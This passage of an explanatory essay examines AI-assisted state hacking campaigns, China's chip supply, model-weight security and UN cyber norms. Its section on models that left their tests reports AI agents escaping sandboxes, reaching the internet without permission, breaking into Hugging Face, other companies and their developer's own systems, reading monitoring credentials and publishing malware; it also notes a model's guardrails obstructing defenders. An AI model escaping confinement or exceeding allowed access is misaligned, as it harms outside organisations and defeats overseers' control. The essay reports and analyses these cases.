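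The AI's contribution was uneven. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes two separate efforts. In one, the group made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, all of which failed. In the other, it used login credentials stolen from ConnectWise's applications to try to enter the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers. The security firm Huntress saw activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 customer accounts, and the attackers got into more than 300 of them.

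So the attack depended on stolen credentials, and nobody has established how the group got them. Huntress noticed that the attackers went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and took this as a sign of "a script working from a target list". Hackers have had scripts like that for decades. AI agents probably helped more once the attackers were inside, with exploring the accounts and changing permissions, though Microsoft cautioned that a successful login does not prove that anyone took data.

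ConnectWise agreed that a Chinese state-aligned group appeared to be responsible, in a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. The statement rested partly on intelligence from Microsoft, so it is not independent confirmation.

Other companies have described campaigns on a similar scale. CrowdStrike, a large American security firm, said that a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda used Artex to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. CrowdStrike thought the suspect in that case was probably in China and had run Artex with Claude Code. The suspect's location is not enough to show that a government ordered the attack.

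### Breaches at American agencies

In late November 2026 the New York Times reported that the CIA and other American spy agencies had found a breach, with early signs pointing to China. On 4 December it reported that officials had become more confident. They now thought that hackers with ties to China were most likely behind several recent breaches, and that the hackers had used Artex (summarised in Constantin, 2026). Some officials and experts said the likely victims also included the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database for police forces, and the Agriculture Department.

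Nobody has shown that the hackers got anything valuable. The CIA system was unclassified and analysed public information, and an American official told the Associated Press that the agency had resolved the problem, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. The case for Chinese responsibility rests largely on unnamed officials, though SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, also gave the Times research on a server the hackers appeared to have rented. But the FBI's public alert about Artex did not connect the tool to these breaches or blame China for them, and Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not establish that the same group broke into the agencies.

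The American government has publicly confirmed AI-run attacks on its agencies. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA says it has responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used Artex or similar tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. It gave no count and named no agencies, as MeriTalk points out in *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. It also did not identify the attackers, leaving attribution to anonymous briefings.

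China denied involvement. Its embassy said that Beijing opposes hacking and accused others of using cyber security to smear China. It also proposed a remedy much like Huang's. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, the spokesperson said countries should "strengthen cooperation and dialogue, formulate new international rules". A government can mean that sincerely and still be behind the breaches, since most governments that spy also want rules. But Chinese officials cannot easily negotiate limits on operations they say do not exist. Trump's response was even less promising for talks. He told Fox News, much as he had told reporters in May, that the two countries spy on each other, and added that he thought America did it better.

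The Straits Times also carried a Financial Times report, citing unspecified security reviews, that the two leading American AI companies remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic said the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had done the reviews without access to Anthropic's systems. If the report is right, a state might steal a frontier model well before an open-weight model catches up.

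### Fast, noisy and unoriginal

In the Artex cases, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster. CISA writes that these tools change neither the techniques attackers use nor the flaws they target. Artex typically tries many exploits against a target, aimed at flaws the victim has not patched. Unlike the zero-days that Mythos Preview found, these flaws already have patches, so installing patches quickly still works as a defence.

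The gap could mean that Chinese state hackers did not yet have a model as good as Mythos Preview. It could also mean that they did not need one, because so many organisations leave old flaws unpatched. Or they may be using AI to find zero-days without being caught.

Joe Lin, the chief executive of Twenty, an American company that works on offensive hacking, told Nextgov that attackers who use AI tools give up stealth and depth. Britain's NCSC likewise wrote that the tools "trade stealth for speed". Artex's bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in a network's records, which fits GPT-6 Astra's weak scores for evading detection.

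Such a noisy tool is a poor fit for pre-positioning, but a state can still use it just for the break-in. Anthropic found signs that the GTG-1002 operators passed their access to other teams after the first stage, so states may use AI to break into many networks quickly, then rely on experienced people to stay hidden in the few that matter.

### North Korea, Russia, Iran and the United States

The public record for other countries is much thinner. Microsoft is the most useful source on North Korea. Its *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published in October, reports that North Korean groups are expanding their use of AI, some much further than others. A month later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, among those using the ARTEX tool, along with China's Salt Typhoon and a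 financially motivated gang that operates from Cambodia. Spies and criminals are therefore using the same tool, which complicates any plan to treat them as separate problems.

In the main case involving Russia, Google reported in November 2025 that hackers linked to the Russian government had attacked Ukraine with malware that used an AI model to generate instructions during the attack. Unlike GTG-1002, these hackers put the AI inside the malware, and people presumably still ran the operation. They probably used AI this way because software that changes its instructions each time is harder for security programs to recognise.

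The Iranian case has the weakest evidence. On 12 November 2026 Bessent said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in cyberattacks that knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker reports that he offered no evidence for the link to a Chinese model and that Chinese state media denied it. Bessent also told CNBC that all AI attacks come from Chinese models. Public evidence contradicts this, since GTG-1002 used Claude and CrowdStrike reported Claude Code in the South Korean attacks. He had threatened sanctions over Chinese models that summer, so his claim about Iran also served a policy he was already pursuing.

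The published cases include hardly any American or Israeli operations, probably because most are reported by American companies and officials, who have little reason to expose their own side or its allies. The NSA had access to Mythos Preview by April, and companies like Twenty exist to support offensive hacking, so American agencies are very likely using AI to hack. There is no good public evidence of how much they use it or whether they are ahead of China. A Chinese official could fairly object that the published cases mostly show what Americans have chosen to look for and disclose.

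### What threat reports cannot show

A company can see only the part of an operation that touches its own products. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude, yet says the campaign probably reflects how hackers use other frontier models too. That may well be true, but Anthropic cannot establish it from its own data. The problem is worse with Artex. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) relays Microsoft's warning that the tool works with almost any model, so no single company's records show all its activity. Microsoft has a good view of logins to its own cloud, which helps explain why its best cases involve cloud accounts, while Amazon sees attackers who touch its decoys.

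Public reports also miss operations that stay secret. Defenders are more likely to notice noisy attacks, which partly explains the finding that AI attacks are noisy. A state could run a model on its own computers to search a copy of a foreign program for zero-days, or to read a million stolen emails, without leaving any trace of the AI on the victim's network. Those may be the most valuable uses a spy agency has for AI.

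Finally, nobody observes how the same operation would have gone without AI. Storm-0940 was guessing passwords and stealing data before Artex existed, and Microsoft describes the tool as speeding up what such groups already did. To measure the difference, investigators would need to know how long the group took to reach a privileged account before it adopted Artex, and how often it succeeded. A figure of three hours is hard to interpret without that comparison. The best indirect evidence is in Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, which reports that officials and specialists thought so many simultaneous intrusions into American agencies looked unusual. But this evidence is ambiguous, because defenders who have just received a string of warnings about Artex look harder and find more.

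Investigators also often infer the use of AI from the speed of an attack, but an attacker can slow down. The NCSC expects that future tools may have stealth built in. If they do, a fall in reported AI attacks could mean that states are using AI less or that they are hiding it better, and readers could not tell which from the reports alone.

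## Do technologists underestimate the security implications of their products?

The people who build AI models and chips understand the technology better than any official does, but Huang's critics doubt that this makes them good judges of the danger. ChinaTalk's explanation of Huang's answer to Patel begins with his career.

For decades Nvidia sold chips to gamers and later to bitcoin miners, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, had almost no reason to deal with Washington. Nvidia's supply chain was among the most international in the world and depended on fifty years of peace in East Asia, which ChinaTalk credits to American military power. So Huang relied on national security without having to think about it. He hoped his chips would one day speed up science. They now serve science, but they also improve the technologies that armies and spy agencies rely on. ChinaTalk thinks he has not come to terms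 with this, and that officials who get in his way must infuriate him.

Huang also has money at stake. ChinaTalk went through the layers of the AI industry and found that only Nvidia and its rival AMD gain commercially when American AI chips go to China. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi argues that selling chips to China is all Huang cares about. Thezvi owns Nvidia shares, so he would not profit from the company's losses.

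ChinaTalk counted more than fifteen podcasts of over an hour that Huang had done since the American chip controls began in October 2022, and almost none seriously raised chips or China. One of his hosts was a former US deputy defence secretary. Huang has said that China does not need Nvidia's chips to build its military. ChinaTalk responds that researchers can find the Chinese military's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware with an ordinary web search. The orders show that the military wants the chips, but not that it needs them.

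Huang could be right despite his narrow career and his large interest in exporting chips. His claim about computing power is the best one to test, because outsiders have tried to measure it.

### Does China already have enough computing power?

Huang said that China had already passed the threshold for the attacks that worried Patel. Later in the interview, Patel compared computing power to enriched uranium. Huang called this a lousy analogy and said one might as well compare electricity to uranium. The comparison supports Huang's argument better than Patel's, because a bomb needs a threshold amount of uranium, while Patel was arguing that a million automated hackers are worse than a thousand. ChinaTalk sides with Patel, arguing that armed forces, like companies, want more computing power as it becomes more productive.

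Current estimates suggest that China is short of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The Chinese figure includes the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's separate count of who owns the leading chips puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one. Huang exaggerated the American lead when he told Patel that the United States had a hundred times more than anywhere else, and in the same conversation he insisted that China had plenty.

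He also argued that China has so much energy that it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but that works only if China can get enough chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the main bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need, although Huang assured Patel that China had plenty of memory too. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported these leaked remarks. Liang had a reason to blame a supplier, since he was explaining to investors why DeepSeek trails its rivals, but his numbers fit Epoch AI's forecast.

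Much of China's computing power comes from American chips. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, traced Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that AISI and CAISI tested, to Nvidia chips that were either smuggled or rented in Thailand. Companies would hardly go to this trouble if Chinese chips were enough. Legal sales could matter even more. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

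Huang has a point, however, when he says that China can make up for some of its chip shortage by other means. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Chinese models should trail American ones by about 13 months based on computing power alone, but the actual gap is about six months. Much of the difference comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

### What a thousand hackers would cost

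Training a frontier model takes many chips, but running one to hack takes far fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours. At that rate, one copy running continuously for a year would make about 570 attempts and cost about $96,000. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy uses the equivalent of one H100. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China has about two million H100 equivalents.

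| Copies running all year | Attempts | Cost | Share of China's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 570,000 | $96 million | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 570 million | $96 billion | 50% |

These are attempts, not successful break-ins. The models' perfect record on Zero Energy is weak evidence of how often they would succeed against a guarded company, because Zero Energy was an undefended simulation that gave them an easier start than a real outsider would get. But even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, a thousand copies would get into about 5,700 networks a year, at $16,800 per network. That is probably more networks than a spy agency could make good use of.

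On these figures, Huang is right about a thousand hackers but wrong about a million. A thousand is enough for an agency that wants secrets from chosen targets, and a shortage of chips will not stop it once it has a good enough model. A country that wanted to search all of its rival's software at once, or attack everywhere on the first day of a war, would need closer to a million. It would then have to take chips away from its own companies, at a cost greater than most countries' military budgets. The table also assumes that the country already has a good enough model, and China's shortage of chips limits it most in training one.

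### Models that left their tests

Huang sells hardware, whereas the companies that train models employ people to measure how dangerous those models are, so they had the best chance of foreseeing the risks. In 2026, models from four of these companies broke into real organisations during tests of their hacking skill.

OpenAI's case went furthest. In July it was testing several models with reduced safeguards, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more troublesome research model that it never meant to release. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with agents working on other problems, but they did both. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)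 reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

OpenAI had warnings before it learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw agents communicating and going online without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. In early July OpenAI opened a security investigation and tightened its systems, but the people in charge did not know how significant their colleagues' observations were, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. It also discovered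 that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems in unintended ways, and it called the incident a "warning shot".

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models do not behave as their developers intend.

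By September Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding in a longer assessment that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed, and admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had also found a fourth case, from January 2026. When Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, it did not know that an earlier Claude model had already broken into outsiders' systems.

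Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini stopped each time once it recognised the systems as real, so Google did not regard it as misaligned. Google told the companies but saw no need to tell the public because it believed the companies had not been harmed. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way to the internet.

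The developers knew that their models might be good at hacking and were testing how good they were. But they overestimated their ability to keep the models confined, and they were slow to recognise what had happened. This is a problem for any deal between governments, because a state can hardly promise to control a model when the model's own developer took a week to learn that it had broken into another company.

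### Guarding the models

A company that believes its model is dangerous has good reason to keep others from stealing it. Whoever takes a model's weights gets many of its abilities without paying to develop them and can run it without safeguards. RAND (2024) proposed five levels of security for weights, each designed to withstand a stronger kind of attacker, from amateurs up to the most capable states. In one of its examples, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the software around a model, while a top state would have more than an 80% chance.

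The security reviews that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on this scale, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) describes that level as protection against organised crime and insiders, which leaves out the state hackers who most concern both governments. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the ratings came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify them. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither had fully reached level three.

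Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security could not stop sophisticated state-backed hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). So ignorance is a poor explanation for the gap. Rosen says that closing it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, giving fewer employees access to sensitive information and controlling suppliers more tightly, all of which could slow work on new models. RAND said in 2024 that its priority measures were feasible within a year but not widely used. Its newer plan for level three lists 262 controls that RAND thinks a company could introduce in six to 12 months. A company that introduces them alone falls behind competitors that don't, which is a standard argument for requiring them of everyone.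 Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says governments should require the companies to do "a lot more".

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some technologists see the dangers and say so publicly. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government about the weaknesses in encryption before they told the public. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed the release of Astra. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of frontier models, and OpenAI agreed, Engadget reports. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the US Commerce Department evaluate their most powerful models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier. The announcement then disappeared from the department's website.

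Sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertisements. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how capable it is, and a frightened government may write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Huang's complaint that chip controls serve "one company" reflects the same suspicion. The suspicion is reasonable because the companies do gain from the attention, and outsiders cannot at first check claims about a model that few people are allowed to use.

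But outsiders, including AISI and the NCSC, have since confirmed several of the claims. The incidents during testing were also bad publicity, and Axios reports that the one at OpenAI led to a subpoena from the attorney general of Alabama. The companies may have exaggerated how much harm these skills would cause, but the skills are real.

ChinaTalk criticises Huang but has its own doubts about that harm. It asks whether hacking has become a "shiny object" that distracts from the weapons that decide wars, and remarks that no future version of Mythos could keep the Strait of Hormuz open. It thinks a new military technology does the most damage when it first appears, before opponents adapt. Against hacking, they could move important systems onto networks not connected to the internet and use wired lines for secure communication. Armies would still need large numbers of weapons. ChinaTalk thinks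 AI has already mattered more in choosing targets and organising supplies than in hacking, citing the American air campaign over Iran.

If that is right, Patel worried too much about hacking as a weapon of war. This does little to help Huang's case, because his chips also serve the military uses that ChinaTalk takes more seriously. The argument also does not apply to espionage, which can do a country great harm without deciding any war. And because a new advantage does not last long, the first months matter more, and Patel wanted to use those months for repairs.

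### Huang's case for openness

In July 2026, with Washington alarmed by Kimi K3, Huang made a fuller argument about safety than he had made to Patel. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, he argued that open models are safer because outside researchers can inspect them, find their weaknesses and build defences, and that relying on a single model would create a single point of failure. He denied that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a back door, saying that a company can alter the model and limit what it can reach. He also wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone, arguing that open models are available anyway and that companies should make powerful models safer by testing them and fixing faults quickly.

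Fortune (2026) reports that during the Hugging Face incident, the guardrails on the first model the company tried to use against the intruding agents kept getting in its team's way, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said afterwards that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. His company has a commercial interest in open models, but it was also the victim, and a safeguard against hackers had just hindered its defence.

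Huang's argument wrongly treats a hosted model and a downloadable one as the same. He asked Anthropic to make Mythos available "as a service", and a company that runs a service can monitor how customers use it, correct faults and close accounts, which nobody can do with weights that people have downloaded. Quick fixes are therefore a much better argument for wide access to Mythos than for releasing the weights of an equally strong model. Huang was also confident that companies could confine open models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, but in the same month OpenAI's agents were breaking out of theirs. He was thinking of a back door to Beijing, not a model given an impossible task, but a company that confines a downloaded model badly may face either problem.

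Huang was partly right that withholding a model achieves little when others are available. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities used in the Hugging Face intrusion. But when he spoke, no open model in AISI's published comparison had equaled Mythos Preview, so the restriction was still giving defenders time.

He has some historical support. From the 1970s to the 1990s, American officials worried that strong encryption in public hands would keep their intelligence agencies from reading messages, and the government restricted its export as if it were a weapon. Engineers and companies replied that banks and computer networks would never be safe without it. The government relaxed most of the restrictions around 2000, and online commerce now depends on strong encryption. The engineers knew less about spying than the officials did but better understood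 what everyone else would need. Encryption is mainly defensive, though, so their success is weaker evidence about a model that can attack as well as defend.

### Ignorance, interest and honest disagreement

Experts can fail to foresee the consequences of their field's discoveries even when they have no product to sell. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard took it seriously, and in early 1939, after the discovery of nuclear fission, he urged other physicists to keep their results from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, partly because it doubted that everyone else would keep quiet. That summer Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible.

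Huang has also made more than one kind of mistake. thezvi recounts that he passed up an early investment in Anthropic because he did not understand how much computing it would need, and that Anthropic then built its business on other companies' chips. Self-interest can't explain this mistake, because it cost Nvidia a great deal. It suggests that he really did underrate how far AI would go. His overstatements of China's computing supply and the American lead look more self-interested, because both make selling China more chips seem harmless.

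Huang does not deny the danger, and may simply disagree with his critics about openness and dialogue. When Patel described Chinese companies reaching the next Mythos first and finding the flaws in American software, Huang said that would not be good and that the United States should not let it happen. thezvi also supports talks with China, but thinks relying on them here is naive, because China has broken such promises before and nobody has explained how to check that it keeps a new one.

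Each kind of mistake needs a different response. Companies that don't know about a threat need information, and governments hold some of it. Rosen argues that AI companies would be safer if they could see classified threat assessments. Telling Anthropic and OpenAI more about Chinese hackers would do less to protect their model weights, because they already know their security is inadequate and are competing with each other. Rules that bind all the companies, or inspectors with real access, would help more. Anthropic has moved in that direction by giving the non-profit METR access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation of the incidents. Neither secret briefings nor inspectors will settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers. That would require counting the cases in which defenders use them, such as Hugging Face's, and those in which attackers do, such as the Artex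 campaigns.

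## What have international cyber norms achieved?

Huang wants countries to agree on what not to use AI for. Governments have already used the kind of dialogue he recommends to agree on some things they should not do with computers. These agreements, called cyber norms, are shared expectations about how states should behave in cyberspace, and they usually have no legal force. The best known are eleven norms that experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on at the United Nations in 2015. States have had more than eleven years to keep or break them, so their record gives some idea of what an agreement about AI and hacking could achieve.

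### How the UN arrived at its norms

The talks began on Russia's initiative, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in Action"). From 2004 the UN convened six successive Groups of Governmental Experts. Governments chose the members, and a group could publish its conclusions only if every member accepted them. Four groups reached agreement, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021.

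The 2013 group agreed for the first time that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace, according to the legal forum Just Security. The 2015 group added the eleven norms in the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Grigsby writes in *The 2015 GGE Report*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the American government had been promoting many of them. The next group broke up in 2017 without a report, after some members, Cuba most openly, objected to text on self-defence and the law of war.

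In 2018 the process split in two when the General Assembly accepted both a Russian proposal for a working group open to every UN member and an American proposal for another group of experts. Both groups finished in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. The experts' report also explained, norm by norm, what governments should do to follow them. A second open working group ran until July 2025, when it adopted its *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025).

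That group produced no new norms, but it created a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during a serious cyber incident. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the directory among the group's main innovations. The directory opened in May 2024, and the UN sends the contacts a test message every six months. Not every country has named a contact.

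The group also produced a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which meets for two weeks a year and reviews how it works every five years. It takes decisions by consensus, so any state can block one. EU Cyber Direct, a research project on cyber diplomacy, points out in *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* that the old groups agreed on texts partly because their time was running out, and a permanent body has no such deadline.

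Its first plenary, in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, adopted agendas for two years and heard each government's view of the threats. Governments also argued about which outside organisations could attend. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that governments blocked 50 of 92, with Russia objecting to 43. According to Kommersant, Moscow said some of the applicants had made politicised judgments, and European states had blocked some Russian organisations. The excluded groups include security companies and incident responders, who often know most about who attacked whom.

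### What the eleven norms ask of states

The norms are voluntary, and several are about being a good neighbour. States should cooperate to keep cyberspace stable, weigh all the evidence after an incident, help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online, including privacy. They should protect their own critical infrastructure and, when asked, help other states whose infrastructure is under attack. They should keep technology supply chains trustworthy and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions. They should not harm one another's computer emergency teams or use their own teams to attack. The three norms that matter most for AI and hacking concern infrastructure, territory and vulnerabilities.

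Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. The norm resembles the target limit described earlier, but it covers only activity contrary to the state's "obligations under international law". A government that thinks its operation is lawful can therefore also think it consistent with the norm. Each state also decides which infrastructure is critical.

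Under the norm on territory, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. The 2021 experts explained that a government that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps to end it, but need not monitor every network in the country. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion piece, argues that nobody has ever applied this rule. Its main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, whose locations are well known and which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. The example supports the argument, though a host government could reply that "internationally wrongful acts" are acts by states, and that private gangs run the compounds.

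The norm on vulnerabilities is the weakest of the three. Under it, states should "encourage responsible reporting" of flaws and share what they know about remedies. A government can encourage companies to report flaws while its own spies keep secret the ones they find. US agencies follow a formal procedure to decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, which could give Chinese intelligence an early look at unpatched flaws. Models like Mythos Preview make this norm far more important than it was in 2015, but its wording leaves governments free to keep secret any flaws such models find.

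### Which law applies?

The norms do not replace international law, which binds states whether or not they accept a particular norm. Every UN report since 2013 has repeated that international law applies in cyberspace, but governments disagree about how it applies.

States disagree about when hacking violates sovereignty. France holds that breaking into computers on its territory can do so even if the intruder causes little harm. Britain has argued that no specific rule of sovereignty forbids this, and that an operation is unlawful only if it amounts to something more, such as force or coercive interference in another state's affairs. A good deal of state hacking is therefore unlawful on the French view, but most of it is lawful on the British view. The UN working group's final report is compatible with both, since it notes only that hacking short of force "may, depending on the circumstances"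 violate sovereignty.

Countries also disagree about how explicitly to apply the law of armed conflict to cyberspace. The 2015 experts mentioned that law's principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, but avoided naming the law itself. They also noted an "inherent right of States to take measures" without using the word "self-defence". China, Russia and Cuba have worried that being more explicit would make cyberspace a legitimate battlefield. Western governments answer that soldiers will hack in wars anyway, and that civilians are better off if the usual limits apply. The 2021 experts moved slightly closer to the Western position by naming the law, but added that this does not encourage conflict.

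Countries have argued longest over whether to write a treaty. The UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records Cuba's argument at the July plenary that voluntary norms depend on political will and that the annual rise in attacks proves them inadequate. Russia also wants binding rules. Most Western governments, led by the United States, want new norms to stay voluntary, and the EU and the Pacific islands would rather carry out the existing ones first. Both arguments have some merit. A treaty would make breaches easier to condemn but not easier to detect. The countries most eager for binding rules also include some whose hackers break the voluntary ones.

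These disagreements weaken the infrastructure norm. It covers only unlawful operations, so states that disagree about what the law prohibits also disagree about what the norm prohibits.

### Have states kept the norms?

The table compares the best-known operations with the norms. The verdicts depend on the usual attributions being right, though the accused governments deny most of them.

| Operation | Norm at stake | Breach? |
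|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Critical infrastructure | Came before the norms; probably a breach otherwise |
| US surveillance, exposed in 2013 | Privacy | Came before the norms; arguable |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Critical infrastructure | Yes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Critical infrastructure; supply chain | Yes |
| Salt Typhoon | Privacy | Mostly ordinary spying |
| Volt Typhoon | Critical infrastructure | Not clearly, because it has damaged nothing |
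| Poland's energy sector, 2025 | Critical infrastructure | Yes |

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the new norms. The same day, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. The group that wrote the infrastructure norm had included a Russian diplomat, Andrey Krutskikh. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting in eastern Ukraine, and the law of armed conflict lets armies attack some power stations, but cutting power to homes had no obvious military purpose.

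That defence is not available for the attack on Poland's energy sector ten years later, because Poland and Russia were not at war.

NotPetya was the most damaging of these operations. In June 2017 hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world within hours, halting operations at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military. The attack breached the infrastructure norm by hitting Ukrainian banks, transport and government offices, and the supply chain norm by using a trusted product to deliver the destructive software.

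NotPetya also reflects badly on the United States. It spread partly through a hacking tool that the NSA had developed and that was later stolen and published. The agency had reportedly used the Windows flaw behind the tool for more than five years before telling Microsoft, which issued a patch three months before the attack. The vulnerability norm did not clearly require the NSA to report the flaw sooner, though doing so would have made NotPetya's victims safer.

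Stuxnet was a program that destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it. Many international lawyers regard it as a use of force. Iran could certainly have called the plant critical infrastructure, so the operation would probably have breached the norms in a report that American and Israeli experts signed five years later. Signing it may look hypocritical, but a government may also support a rule because it has seen what happens without one, and the United States has more networked infrastructure to lose than Iran does.

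### Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and the limits of the text

The Chinese cases are harder, and they matter more to the argument about AI because they resemble what a state would use capable models for.

The infrastructure norm covers damage and interrupted service, and Volt Typhoon's pre-positioning had caused no outages by May 2026. China could therefore reasonably argue that it has kept to the letter of the norm, but it denies responsibility instead. The best counter-argument comes from the UN Charter, which bans threats of force as well as force. A hidden foothold ordinarily isn't a threat, because the victim doesn't know it is there. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present reportedly took this as a tacit admission and a warning. If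 they understood correctly, the foothold had become something close to a threat.

Salt Typhoon, the operation against telephone companies, is easier to assess against the norms. Telephone networks are critical infrastructure by any definition, but the phones kept working. None of the eleven norms forbids spying on another government, and the 2015 report says they do not restrict anything that international law otherwise permits.

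The operation was so large that it may have violated the human rights norm, which asks states to respect UN resolutions on privacy in the digital age. The UN passed the first of these in 2013 in response to Edward Snowden, an American contractor who showed journalists how much of the world's telephone and internet traffic the NSA was collecting. If exposing the phone data of nearly every American violated the norm, much of the collection Snowden revealed did too, so neither government is likely to invoke it.

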